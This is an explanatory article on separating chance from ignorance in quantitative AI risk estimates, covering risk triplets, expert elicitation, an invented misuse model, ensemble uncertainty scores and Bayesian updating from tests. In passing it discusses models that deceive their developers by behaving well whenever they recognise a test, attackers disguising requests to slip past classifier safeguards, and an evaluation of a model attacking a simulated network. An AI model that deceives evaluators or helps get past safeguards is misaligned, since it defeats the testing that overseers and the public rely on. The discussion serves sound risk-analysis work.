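# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in quantitative AI risk estimates

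## What does a quantitative estimate of AI risk contain?

A quantitative artificial intelligence (AI) risk estimate gives numbers for how likely an AI system is to cause or contribute to harm and how large that harm would be. These numbers are usually ranges. Aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, both widen the ranges. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and earthquake hazards have used this distinction for decades. Estimates of AI risk are much newer, and analysts have not settled on a standard way to make them.

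Regulators have nevertheless begun to ask for such estimates. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on providers of the most advanced AI models to model and estimate the systemic risks of their products with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods and that specialists do not agree on what they are. AI companies mostly test what a model can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a test score is an input to a risk estimate, not its result. The damage from a model that can write working malware, for example, depends on who uses it, whom they attack and which defences are in place.

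### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan (1997) recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that a committee of the Society for Risk Analysis spent four years trying to define "risk", then gave up and suggested that each author explain their own usage. Much of the work on AI risk modelling relies on an earlier definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, they held that asking about a risk means asking three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen?

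An answer to the three questions is a triplet: a scenario S, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the set of all such triplets, R = {(Sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where i numbers the scenarios. For an AI system, one triplet might combine the scenario "a criminal group uses the system to break into a hospital's network", its probability over the coming year, and the resulting loss of money or lives.

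The definition separates a risk from its source, which Kaplan and Garrick called a hazard. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner, because the liner is a safeguard. Similarly, a dangerous capability in an AI model is a hazard, and the risk also depends on what stands between the capability and the harm.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death give the same product, yet few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead described risk as probability *and* consequence, and drew it as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more. Analysts seldom know how often each scenario would occur, so the full definition replaces the single curve with a family of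 curves that together show how sure the analyst is of the frequencies.

No list of scenarios is complete. Critics made this point about the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a nuclear accident by breaking it into smaller events. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. They proposed estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. That fact is informative after many years of operating similar plants, but much less so for a technology that changes from year to year. Jackson and colleagues add that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, whereas general-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended environments. The "other" category therefore probably holds a larger share of the risk for AI than for a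 reactor.

### Frequency, probability of success and harm

Most published models of AI misuse compute each scenario in the same way:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If criminals launch 1,000 attacks of some type a year, 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, the expected harm is $1 million a year. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected harm from each type of cyberattack this way, with and without AI, and add up the differences to get the extra harm due to AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the research organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) split the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, because AI could affect each separately, by drawing in new attackers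 and by letting each one work faster.

The probability of success is often itself a product of several probabilities. An attack may require several steps to all succeed, and each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If there are five steps, each with a 50% chance, the overall chance of success is about 3%.

Breaking the risk into factors gives specialists smaller questions that are easier to answer. But the formula returns an average, and Kaplan and Garrick warned that an average hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare enormous ones. An analyst can recover some of the missing information by keeping the scenarios separate and giving each factor a range.

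### Reading a range

A **parameter** is a number used as input to a risk model, such as attempts per year. When analysts cannot settle on one value for a parameter, they give it a **distribution**, which spreads probability over its possible values. A **percentile** is the value below which a given percentage of the probability lies, and the **median** is the 50th percentile. A **90% interval** normally runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, leaving a 5% chance that the true value is below the interval and a 5% chance that it is above.

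Anterola and colleagues take their figure for global cybercrime damage from an early 2026 estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Such a wide interval is unsurprising because the records are incomplete. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because it excludes unreported losses.

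The **mean** is the probability-weighted average. It can lie far from the median when a distribution has a long upper tail, because a few extreme values pull the mean upward. If nine incidents out of ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $1 billion, the median cost is $1 million and the mean is about $101 million.

One distribution with such a tail is the **lognormal**, which suits quantities that an analyst knows only to within a factor. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The distribution is symmetric around its median in ratios instead of differences, so if the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the 5th percentile is one tenth of it. Lognormal quantities are never negative, and the product of several independent ones is also lognormal, which is convenient for models that multiply factors.

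### Why the numbers rest on judgement

Insurers can estimate the rate of car accidents by counting them, but analysts of AI risk have little to count. Murray and colleagues judge that reports of AI incidents are too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and Touzet and colleagues add that tests in conditions close to real use are intractable. Most analysts therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from specialists. This is consistent with the view of Kaplan and Garrick, who described statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling the lack of data.

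In the procedure that Murray and colleagues follow, each expert first works alone. For every parameter, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them privately before the analysts combine them.

One step in the SaferAI team's ransomware scenario shows how much judgement such numbers contain. The team put the attacker's chance of running malicious code on a small company's computers at 50%, with an interval from 20% to 90%, and noted that its source material was weak. To test its review process, the team showed an outside expert a falsified estimate of 85%, with an interval from 60% to 95%. He replied that the figures looked a little high and suggested 60%, with an interval from 40% to 80%. Encouragingly, his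 answer was closer to the original estimate. However, he was only one reviewer, he knew that some values might be false, and his best guess still differed from the team's by ten percentage points.

Analysts also use expert judgement to estimate the probability of events that nobody has observed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists over repeated rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years. Such estimates cannot be derived from records of past events or checked against them. Some analysts are cautious for this reason. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine detailed models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative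 Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but advise against using their exact results for decisions yet.

### An invented example

The same machinery is easier to follow on a small model. The one below is pure invention: its numbers describe no real system and come from no data. Call it the illustrative model. A company offers an AI system to the public, and some people try to misuse it. The number of serious incidents per year is

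r = n × s × f

where n is the number of attempts per year, s the chance that an attempt gets past the company's safeguards, and f the chance that an attempt which gets past them causes serious harm. All three inputs are lognormal.

| Input | Median | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| n, attempts per year | 20 | 5 to 80 | about 29 |
| s, chance of getting past safeguards | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 | about 0.027 |
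| f, chance that a bypass causes serious harm | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 | about 0.081 |

The means follow from the other columns. For a lognormal quantity, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645, and the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). For s, σ is ln(10) ÷ 1.645, or about 1.40, so the mean is 2.7 times the median. The wider the interval, the further the mean is above the median.

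The model makes three simplifications. It counts serious incidents regardless of severity, so it leaves out the harm factor of the usual formula. It also treats the inputs as independent, so knowing one would not help an analyst estimate the other two. In reality, weak safeguards could attract more attempts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method, which does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success. Finally, the model uses lognormal distributions, which have no upper limit, for s and f, although both are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. Values above 1 turn up in about one draw in 2,000 for s and one in 900 for f, too rarely to matter here. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting Beta distributions, which for probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

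With every input at its median, r is 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01, or one serious incident in a century. When all three inputs vary, the 90% interval for r is about 0.0004 to 0.2.

### Two ranges that look alike

Suppose a company's risk summary forecasts "0 to 3 incidents next year". The range may reflect only chance. If incidents occur independently at a known average rate of one a year, about 37% of years will have none, 37% will have one, 18% two and 6% three, and fewer than 2% will have more than three. In this case, the analyst knows the rate exactly but still cannot predict how many incidents will occur next year.

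The interval from the illustrative model, "0.0004 to 0.2 incidents a year", is a range for the rate of serious incidents, not for the number in a given year, which must be a whole number. At the low end the company would see a serious incident about once in 2,500 years, and at the high end about once in five. The rate has one value, which stays the same from year to year. The interval describes ignorance of that value, because nobody knows n, s and f. Whether an incident happens in a given year also depends on chance. Even at a rate of 0.2, about four years in five would pass without one.

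The wording of an estimate often blurs the two kinds of uncertainty. A reader who sees "0 to 3" without an explanation cannot tell whether the analyst knew the rate or was guessing at it. Published work has the same problem. In the abstract of their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write that their approach allows claims such as an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damages, which reads as a forecast of a year's damage. Their introduction instead gives the example of being 90% confident that the *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion, which is a claim about an unknown average. They say that all the randomness in their simulation represents ignorance about the parameters and none of it represents variation in outcomes. The simulation therefore supports the claim about expected damage but would need further work to support the forecast.

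The difference between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty matters to someone deciding whether to release an AI system. Further testing could narrow the range of 0.0004 to 0.2, perhaps by enough to change the decision, but even if the rate were known, testing could not reveal whether a given year will bring no incidents or three.

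## What separates randomness from ignorance?

Analysts usually tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart by asking whether learning more would reduce them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies this test in its guidance on reactor risk assessment. It defines aleatory uncertainty as uncertainty that learning more about the system cannot reduce, and it counts both gaps in knowledge about the system and doubts about the analyst's model as epistemic.

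A more precise definition uses a model that gives a probability for every outcome once the analyst has filled in its rates and mechanisms. Aleatory uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains, and epistemic uncertainty is the analyst's doubt about which rates and mechanisms to fill in. Both definitions give the same answer for the number of sixes in ten rolls of a fair die, but they can disagree in harder cases because "learning more" can mean many things.

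### Hard cases for the test

Before someone tosses a fair coin, most people would call the uncertainty about the result aleatory. Once the coin has landed and is covered by a hand, the uncertainty is epistemic, because the result exists and anyone could lift the hand to see it. The probability of heads is still 50%. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter by a panel that reviewed a method for estimating earthquake hazards, uses this example to argue that the label need not matter to a bettor, who should accept the same odds before and after the toss. Even the label before the toss is open to dispute, because, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, an observer who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result with better than even odds.

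A pseudo-random number generator is a program that computes a random-looking sequence of numbers from a starting number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so someone who has the seed and the program can predict every number, while for anyone else the next number is as unpredictable as the roll of a die. Strictly speaking, the uncertainty is reducible, but analysts still use these generators to stand in for chance. This does no harm because the seed is unrelated to the quantity they are studying. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) takes a similar approach to machine-learning methods that involve randomness, treating the seed as another input to a deterministic procedure and counting its effect as part of the variation in the data.

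At each step, a language model computes a probability for every next fragment of text, and a sampling program draws one using pseudo-random numbers. The same model with the same settings may therefore refuse a dangerous request in one run and comply in the next. A tester who fixes the seed can often reproduce an output exactly, but future users will have different seeds. For a risk estimate, it makes sense to treat the draw as chance and the share of runs in which the model complies as an unknown rate. If the model complies in 2 runs out of 100, the 90% interval for that rate is about 0.4% to 6%. Ten thousand runs would narrow the interval to a fraction of a percentage point. Whether to estimate the chance of compliance per run or over many attempts depends on the question. At a rate of 2% per run, a user who tries 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the runs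 are independent.

Once training has ended, whether a particular model is disposed to deceive its developers is a fact about that model, like the face of the covered coin. A 10% probability that the model is deceptive therefore describes the analyst's ignorance. Before training, some of the uncertainty might have been aleatory, if the same process would produce a deceptive model from some random starting points and an honest one from others. Some of the uncertainty is also about the meaning of "deceptive", since it is unclear how often, and in which situations, a model must deceive to count as deceptive. *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a classification from ecology that treats vague language as a separate category, linguistic uncertainty.

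The deception case also shows that calling uncertainty "reducible" is incomplete unless the analyst specifies the evidence. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass however many tests it recognised. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a general result with the same structure. In its example, every observation in region 0 is a fair coin flip, and every observation in region 1 equals the same hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. No number of observations from region 0 reveals anything about region 1, but a single observation from region 1 reveals the bit. The paper is about prediction, not deception, but ordinary tests could correspond to region 0 and the situations in which a model would deceive could correspond to region 1.

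Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how evidence is gathered. He distinguishes uncertainty that more data of the same type would remove from uncertainty that only a different source of data would remove. Some cases fall between the two, because a small share of ordinary observations comes from region 1. The amount of data needed is then inversely proportional to that share. If one test in 10,000 puts a model in a situation where it would deceive, 1,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of including such a situation. Evidence of another type, such as a study of the model's internal workings, might do better.

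The number of people who will attempt misuse next year combines both kinds of uncertainty. If the company in the illustrative model knew that n was exactly 20 a year and that attempts were independent, chance alone would give a 90% range of 13 to 28 attempts in a year. The 90% interval for the rate itself is 5 to 80, so ignorance matters more than chance here. CSET, a Georgetown think tank, holds that this is true of AI risk in general. But attempts may not be independent. If one person publishes a method that works, hundreds may copy it, and the count will vary more from year to year. An analyst would have to learn how much it varies from data. Li and colleagues make the same point in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* about wind loads on buildings, where engineers look "with imperfect glasses at a random reality".

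Unlike wind, attackers also have intentions. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats the goals, motivations and capabilities of possible attackers as epistemic, because intelligence agencies can investigate them. It adds that investigation may increase uncertainty. If a company discovered a criminal market for ways around its safeguards, it might reasonably widen its interval for n. Calling an uncertainty epistemic therefore means that evidence bears on it, even though some evidence may increase it.

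### Is the line real?

Many writers treat the distinction between randomness and ignorance as a fact about the world. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) calls aleatory uncertainty objective and says that it persists even under complete information. *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2018) describes the variables behind it as "truly random". Radioactive decay is probably the best example for this view. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing about an atom determines when it will decay, so better instruments would not help predict it. Researchers with different beliefs also measure the same half-life, which suggests that the probability is a property of the atom, not of the researcher's beliefs.

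But few inputs to an AI risk model resemble atoms, because attacks, software flaws and staff mistakes have causes that an observer could trace. If complete information is the standard, nearly all the uncertainty in the illustrative model might be epistemic. Some of next year's attacks may still be undetermined today if tiny quantum events can grow into large differences, but nobody can measure how many, so this possibility does not help an analyst classify the inputs.

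Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none, so the distinction depends on the modeller. The best support for this view is an example from the National Academies earthquake panel. One analyst may model earthquakes in the eastern United States as random events with a steady average rate, while another may model them as the product of an uncertain number of faults, each with an unknown location, extent and state of stress. Because so little is known about the faults, both models give about the same average hazard and total uncertainty, but the fault model attributes far more of that uncertainty to ignorance.

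The uncertainty in f, the chance that a bypass of the safeguards causes serious harm, can also be treated as either aleatory or epistemic. One analyst treats each bypass as a random draw with a 5% chance of serious harm, so the uncertainty is aleatory. Another assumes that 5% of the people who get past the safeguards have the skill and intent to cause serious harm, and that these people always succeed. An investigator could find out whether a given person is one of them, so the uncertainty about that person's bypass is epistemic. Both analysts put the probability of serious harm from the next bypass at 5%. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) supports this reading, calling the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining", and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) similarly notes that a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

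One objection is that a distinction which changes with the model is arbitrary, and so is any conclusion that depends on it. This concern led the earthquake panel to question whether analysts need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all. The objection is weaker when the question being asked determines which model is appropriate, as it often does. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, an NRC training lecture, gives the example of a crack in a weld, whose growth depends on the local composition of the metal. The composition varies by chance if the location is picked at random, but for one specific weld it is a fact that an inspector could in principle establish. The panel also accepted that the distinction is fairly stable within one class of models, but asked analysts to justify their choice of class. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition still has a weakness, because a modeller who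 has not looked hard for evidence can label ignorance as chance. Listing the types of evidence the modeller considered would make this easier to spot.

Subjectivists think all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. They see a probability as a person's degree of belief, whether it concerns a future coin toss or a coin that has already landed and been covered. The statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Morris DeGroot held this view, and the nuclear engineer George Apostolakis presented it to safety analysts in a 1990 article in *Science*. Bensi and colleagues describe a similar view among some ecologists, who classify inherent randomness as epistemic on the grounds that processes appear random only to people who lack information about them.

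The covered coin is the subjectivists' best argument, because relabeling the uncertainty doesn't change the bet. Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, writes that at a basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty" and that attempts to divide it into types are questionable. The earthquake panel came close to agreeing, concluding that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic.

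Beliefs about a rate and beliefs about a single event respond differently to evidence. A thousand tosses will show whether a coin is biased, but if the coin is fair, the next toss is as uncertain as before. An analyst who merges the two kinds of belief cannot tell which studies are worth doing. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen add that ignorance of a shared cause links events that would otherwise be independent, and an analyst who treats this ignorance as chance may miss the link. Subjectivists can accept all of this. Winkler, for example, grants that the distinction reflects important modelling issues, including how to structure a model and what information to gather, but he prefers to address them directly rather than through types of uncertainty. The NRC lecture keeps the labels "aleatory" and "epistemic" for convenience, but accepts that, on the subjective view, aleatory models only help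 analysts express and explain their beliefs.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's approach is the most practical of the three for AI risk estimates, provided the analyst states the question, the model and the obtainable evidence. It does not require anyone to decide whether a cyberattack is truly random.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Risk analysts usually divide epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty, a division that Vesely and Rasmuson proposed in the 1980s and the NRC still follows.

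**Parameter uncertainty** is doubt about the values to put into a model whose form the analyst accepts. It shrinks as data accumulate. In the NRC lecture's figures for American reactors, explosive valves failed 3 times in 713 trials, and emergency diesel generators failed 214 times in 75,452. Both failure rates are well below 1%, but three more failures would double the estimate for the valves and barely change the one for the generators. In the illustrative model, the intervals for n, s and f express parameter uncertainty.

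**Model uncertainty** is doubt about the form of the model. The NRC uses the term where several approaches are available, none is clearly more correct than the others, and the choice affects the result. In the illustrative model, r = n × s × f assumes that attempts are independent. Another model might let attackers learn from one another, so that s rises with n. Analysts usually address model uncertainty by adopting an approach that specialists widely accept or by checking how much the result changes under the alternatives. Sometimes they can also measure it. In an example from the NRC lecture, researchers compared a simple formula for the speed of fire along electrical cables with experiments. The median ratio of real to predicted speed was about 15, with a 90% interval from about 4 to 57. If the formula was at fault, more precise inputs would not have corrected an error of that size.

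**Completeness uncertainty** comes from whatever the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. The illustrative model covers only misuse of a service that the company controls, so it leaves out accidents in ordinary use and thieves who copy the system and run it without safeguards. For known omissions like these, the NRC accepts a bounding analysis showing that even a pessimistic estimate of the missing risk is small. For unrecognised omissions, it relies on other protections, such as safety margins. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category was an attempt to quantify the risk from these unrecognised omissions.

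The boundaries between the three are not sharp. Suppose the analyst adds to the illustrative model a parameter for how much attackers learn from one another, with zero meaning not at all. Choosing between two models then becomes choosing a value for that parameter. The NRC acknowledges that no precise line separates parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty, although it treats them differently in practice. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* also separates epistemic uncertainty from "ontological" uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a model's variables and categories are adequate. Kutej and Rass treat ignorance as a category of its own, for cases in which an analyst cannot even give a plausible range.

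### The same words in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "aleatory" and "epistemic" more narrowly, to describe the uncertainty in a trained system's prediction about one input. This usage spread after work by Gal in 2016 and by Kendall and Gal in 2017. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, traces part of the confusion to the word "model". In machine learning, it usually means the trained system or the class of systems from which training selects one, because researchers often know little about the process that generated their data. Risk analysts use it to mean a description of how harm comes about.

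The most common measure relies on entropy, which expresses how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 when the answer is certain. Researchers often train several copies of a system from different random starting points, a set called an ensemble, and compare their predictions:

epistemic = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

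The first term on the right is the "total" uncertainty and the second is the "aleatoric" part, as this field spells it. Suppose ten copies of a classifier judge whether a request to an AI system is malicious. If every copy gives a probability of 50%, both terms are 1 bit and the epistemic score is 0. If five copies are certain it is malicious and five are certain it is not, the average prediction is still 50%, but each copy has an entropy of 0, so the epistemic score is 1 bit. In effect, the score measures disagreement between the copies.

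Critics have objected to this usage on several grounds. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a case like the five-against-five split. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement, it is as high as possible in this case. If it means the number of explanations that are still possible, it is close to zero, because only two remain. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use "aleatoric" for several different quantities, including the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the uncertainty that would remain in a system's predictions after unlimited data. They recommend starting from the decision that the prediction will inform and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the loss that the decision-maker expects from the best available action, and its reducible part is the amount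 by which new data would lower that loss.

Young shows that the field's measure of epistemic uncertainty also conflicts with the field's own definition. Kendall and Gal defined epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In the example with two regions, the entropy measure counts all the uncertainty about region 1 as epistemic, yet no amount of training data from region 0 removes any of it. Young also proves that, for one family of training methods, disagreement within an ensemble falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. For networks that fit their training data exactly, the disagreement reflects their random starting values, scaled by a setting that the engineer chooses. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate fell by a factor of about a thousand while the quantity it was supposed to measure did not change.

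Even a perfect score of this type would not measure the epistemic uncertainty of a risk estimate. If the company in the illustrative model uses the ten copies to block malicious requests, the score describes one request, in bits. The parameter s is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, across all the attempts that people will make, and the uncertainty about it is a range of probabilities. The score and this uncertainty can move in opposite directions. An attacker may disguise a request so well that all ten copies classify it as harmless with high confidence, so the epistemic score is 0 on exactly the requests that make s high. The copies' classifications may also differ on many requests while the company knows s well. If 100 of 10,000 realistic test attacks got through, s would be close to 1%, with a 90% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%, whatever the scores were.

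Making the test attacks realistic is the hard part, because attackers change their methods once they learn what the classifier blocks. Testers can use high scores to find the kinds of requests on which the copies had little training. The scores cannot help with n or f, which depend on people outside the system, or with forms of harm that the risk model leaves out.

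## What does it mean to put a probability on a probability?

In the illustrative model, s is a probability, and its 90% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.1. The interval comes from a **second-order distribution**, a probability distribution over an unknown probability or rate. Kaplan and Garrick called this format "probability of frequency" because the two levels mean different things. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which they measured by comparison with a lottery. Someone who puts 63.2% on an event is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed basket of 1,000.

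For s, the frequency is the share of attempts that would get past the safeguards if a very large number of people tried. The probability is the analyst's confidence in each possible share. The analyst can use one number to give the chance that the next attempt will get through, but needs a probability distribution over the possible shares to forecast how many of the next 10,000 will.

### Is a belief about a belief empty?

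Kaplan and Garrick reported that whenever an analyst presents a risk curve, someone asks how confident the analyst is in it. If the curve already expresses confidence, the question becomes "How confident are you in your state of confidence?", a question they admitted seems unanswerable.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl explained in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987) why it is hard to interpret a probability of a probability. Probabilities normally attach to statements that observation can check, but nobody can check whether the chance of rain yesterday was 30%, because observation shows only whether it rained. Reading the number as a degree of belief does not help, since a person has only one state of certainty about an event at any time, and it is unclear what a second one would measure. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, a paper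 from the same debate, asks why anyone who doubts a probability should be certain of the distribution placed over it. If that distribution is also doubtful, it needs another distribution over it, and so on without end.

Kaplan and Garrick answer that the inner number is a long-run frequency, not a belief. The philosopher Henry Kyburg gives a clear example in *Higher Order Probabilities*, also from 1987. A die may be loaded in various ways, and each way corresponds to six long-run frequencies, one per face. The loading is a feature of the die, and an analyst can have degrees of belief about it as about any other fact. The same holds for s, provided the analyst specifies which attempts, by which people, against which version of the safeguards. But whether one particular trained model is disposed to deceive its developers is a single fact with no long-run frequency, so a 90% interval of "5%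 to 20%" around the probability that it is needs some other justification.

Bruno de Finetti, one of the subjectivists, showed that an analyst can reach a second-order distribution without assuming that a true rate exists. His theorem concerns sequences that the analyst considers **exchangeable**, meaning that the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. If an analyst holds this view of an unlimited sequence of successes and failures, the probability of any particular run with k successes in n trials must have the form

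∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

Here θ behaves like an unknown success rate and F like a distribution over it. Suppose someone gives a 1/2 chance that the first attempt succeeds and a 1/3 chance that the first two both succeed. If the attempts were independent with a known success rate of 1/2, the chance that both succeed would be 1/4, so these beliefs imply doubt about the rate, even though neither is a belief about a rate. A uniform distribution over rates from 0 to 1 would produce exactly these figures. The theorem relies on exchangeability, which fails if attackers learn from one another, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones.

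Pearl's own answer also covers single events. He compares an ordinary coin with one made in a dishonest gambler's basement. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being biased to land heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of being biased to land tails 60% of the time. For Pearl, being unsure of a probability means knowing of reasonably likely conditions that would change the estimate if they turned out to be true. A causal model that lists such conditions already contains the second-order distribution, so he concludes that analysts need no special theory for it. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) restates the idea in modern terms, treating higher-order probabilities as conditional expectations within one model.

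The weak point is the choice of conditions because, as de Finetti warned, a clever choice could produce any spread around the same estimate. Pearl therefore allows only conditions that are causes of the event or of the evidence at hand. A hidden bell that rings whenever the coin lands heads would reveal the result, but knowing that the bell exists doesn't make anyone less sure that the chance is 50%. On this view, an interval around the probability that a model is deceptive is meaningful if the analyst can name the conditions behind it, such as whether the model's training rewarded misleading answers, and say how much each would change the estimate.

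*Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018) describes another kind of doubt: uncertainty about what opinion one ought to have. Kaplan and Garrick assumed that two rational people with the same information must reach the same probabilities. Even if this is true, an analyst may not know what a perfectly rational person would conclude from thin and confusing evidence. The ranges experts give often mix this doubt with doubt about a rate.

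### One event needs only the mean

For a bet on one event, only the mean of the second-order distribution matters. Kyburg shows that anyone whose probability for the event differed from that mean would accept bets that guarantee a loss. For s, the median is 1% but the mean is about 2.7%, so an analyst who accepts the distribution should put the chance that the next attempt gets through at about 2.7%. Averaging also partly answers the regress of probabilities on probabilities. An analyst who gives two curves for s equal weight can average them into one curve, and a third or fourth level reduces in the same way. But averaging does not make the result reliable, because a small error at a high level can change a decision just as one at a low level can.

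Engineers also put probabilities on probabilities. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, assign a distribution to a structure's failure probability because some of the structure's properties are unknown. The mean of this distribution equals the single failure probability that an analyst would get by combining chance and ignorance from the start. They use the rest of the distribution to determine which experiments would be informative.

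The width is mainly useful for judging how much new evidence would change the estimate. Pearl's two coins both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but ten heads in a row would raise the estimate for the gambler's coin to about 54% and leave the ordinary coin's unchanged. Pearl also takes a medical example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient referred to a specialist may have a 10% chance of stomach cancer because 10% of patients at that clinic have it. The doctor would ask more questions before doing anything invasive. If the chance is still 10% after all the questions, an endoscopy may be reasonable, because nothing further the patient could say would change the estimate much. With repeated events, the width also changes the probabilities themselves, as the 1/3 and 1/4 above show.

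### From test results to a distribution

Bayes' theorem converts test results into a second-order distribution. The analyst starts with a distribution for the rate, called the prior, and multiplies its value at each possible rate by the probability of the observed results at that rate. Rescaling the product so that it totals 1 gives the new distribution, called the posterior.

For tests with two outcomes, the convenient prior is the **Beta distribution**. Beta(a, b) is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and has mean a/(a + b). The probability of k successes in n independent trials is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, so multiplying the two only adds the exponents:

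Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

A Beta(a, b) prior acts like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats all rates as equally plausible.

Suppose the company in the illustrative model makes 1,000 realistic test attacks and none gets past the safeguards. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no successes would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. This is an example of the "rule of three": after no events in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. If the true rate were above that limit, the chance of seeing no events would be less than 5%. To say that the rate is *probably* below 0.3%, the analyst needs a prior. The three priors below would all be defensible.

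| Prior for s | 5th percentile after the tests | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.005% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), which favours rates near 0 and 1 | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Lognormal from the illustrative model | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The upper ends nearly agree, while the lower ends differ by a factor of about 100. Kaplan made the same point about laboratory animals. If none of a hundred mice gets sick, the experiment rules out high rates but cannot determine which of the remaining low rates is the true one. An upper limit can also sound more reassuring than it is. A failure rate of 0.3% in a service that handles a million requests a day would mean 3,000 failures daily.

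A published test with some successes shows how chance and ignorance combine. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview performed when attacking a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model completed the full attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average.

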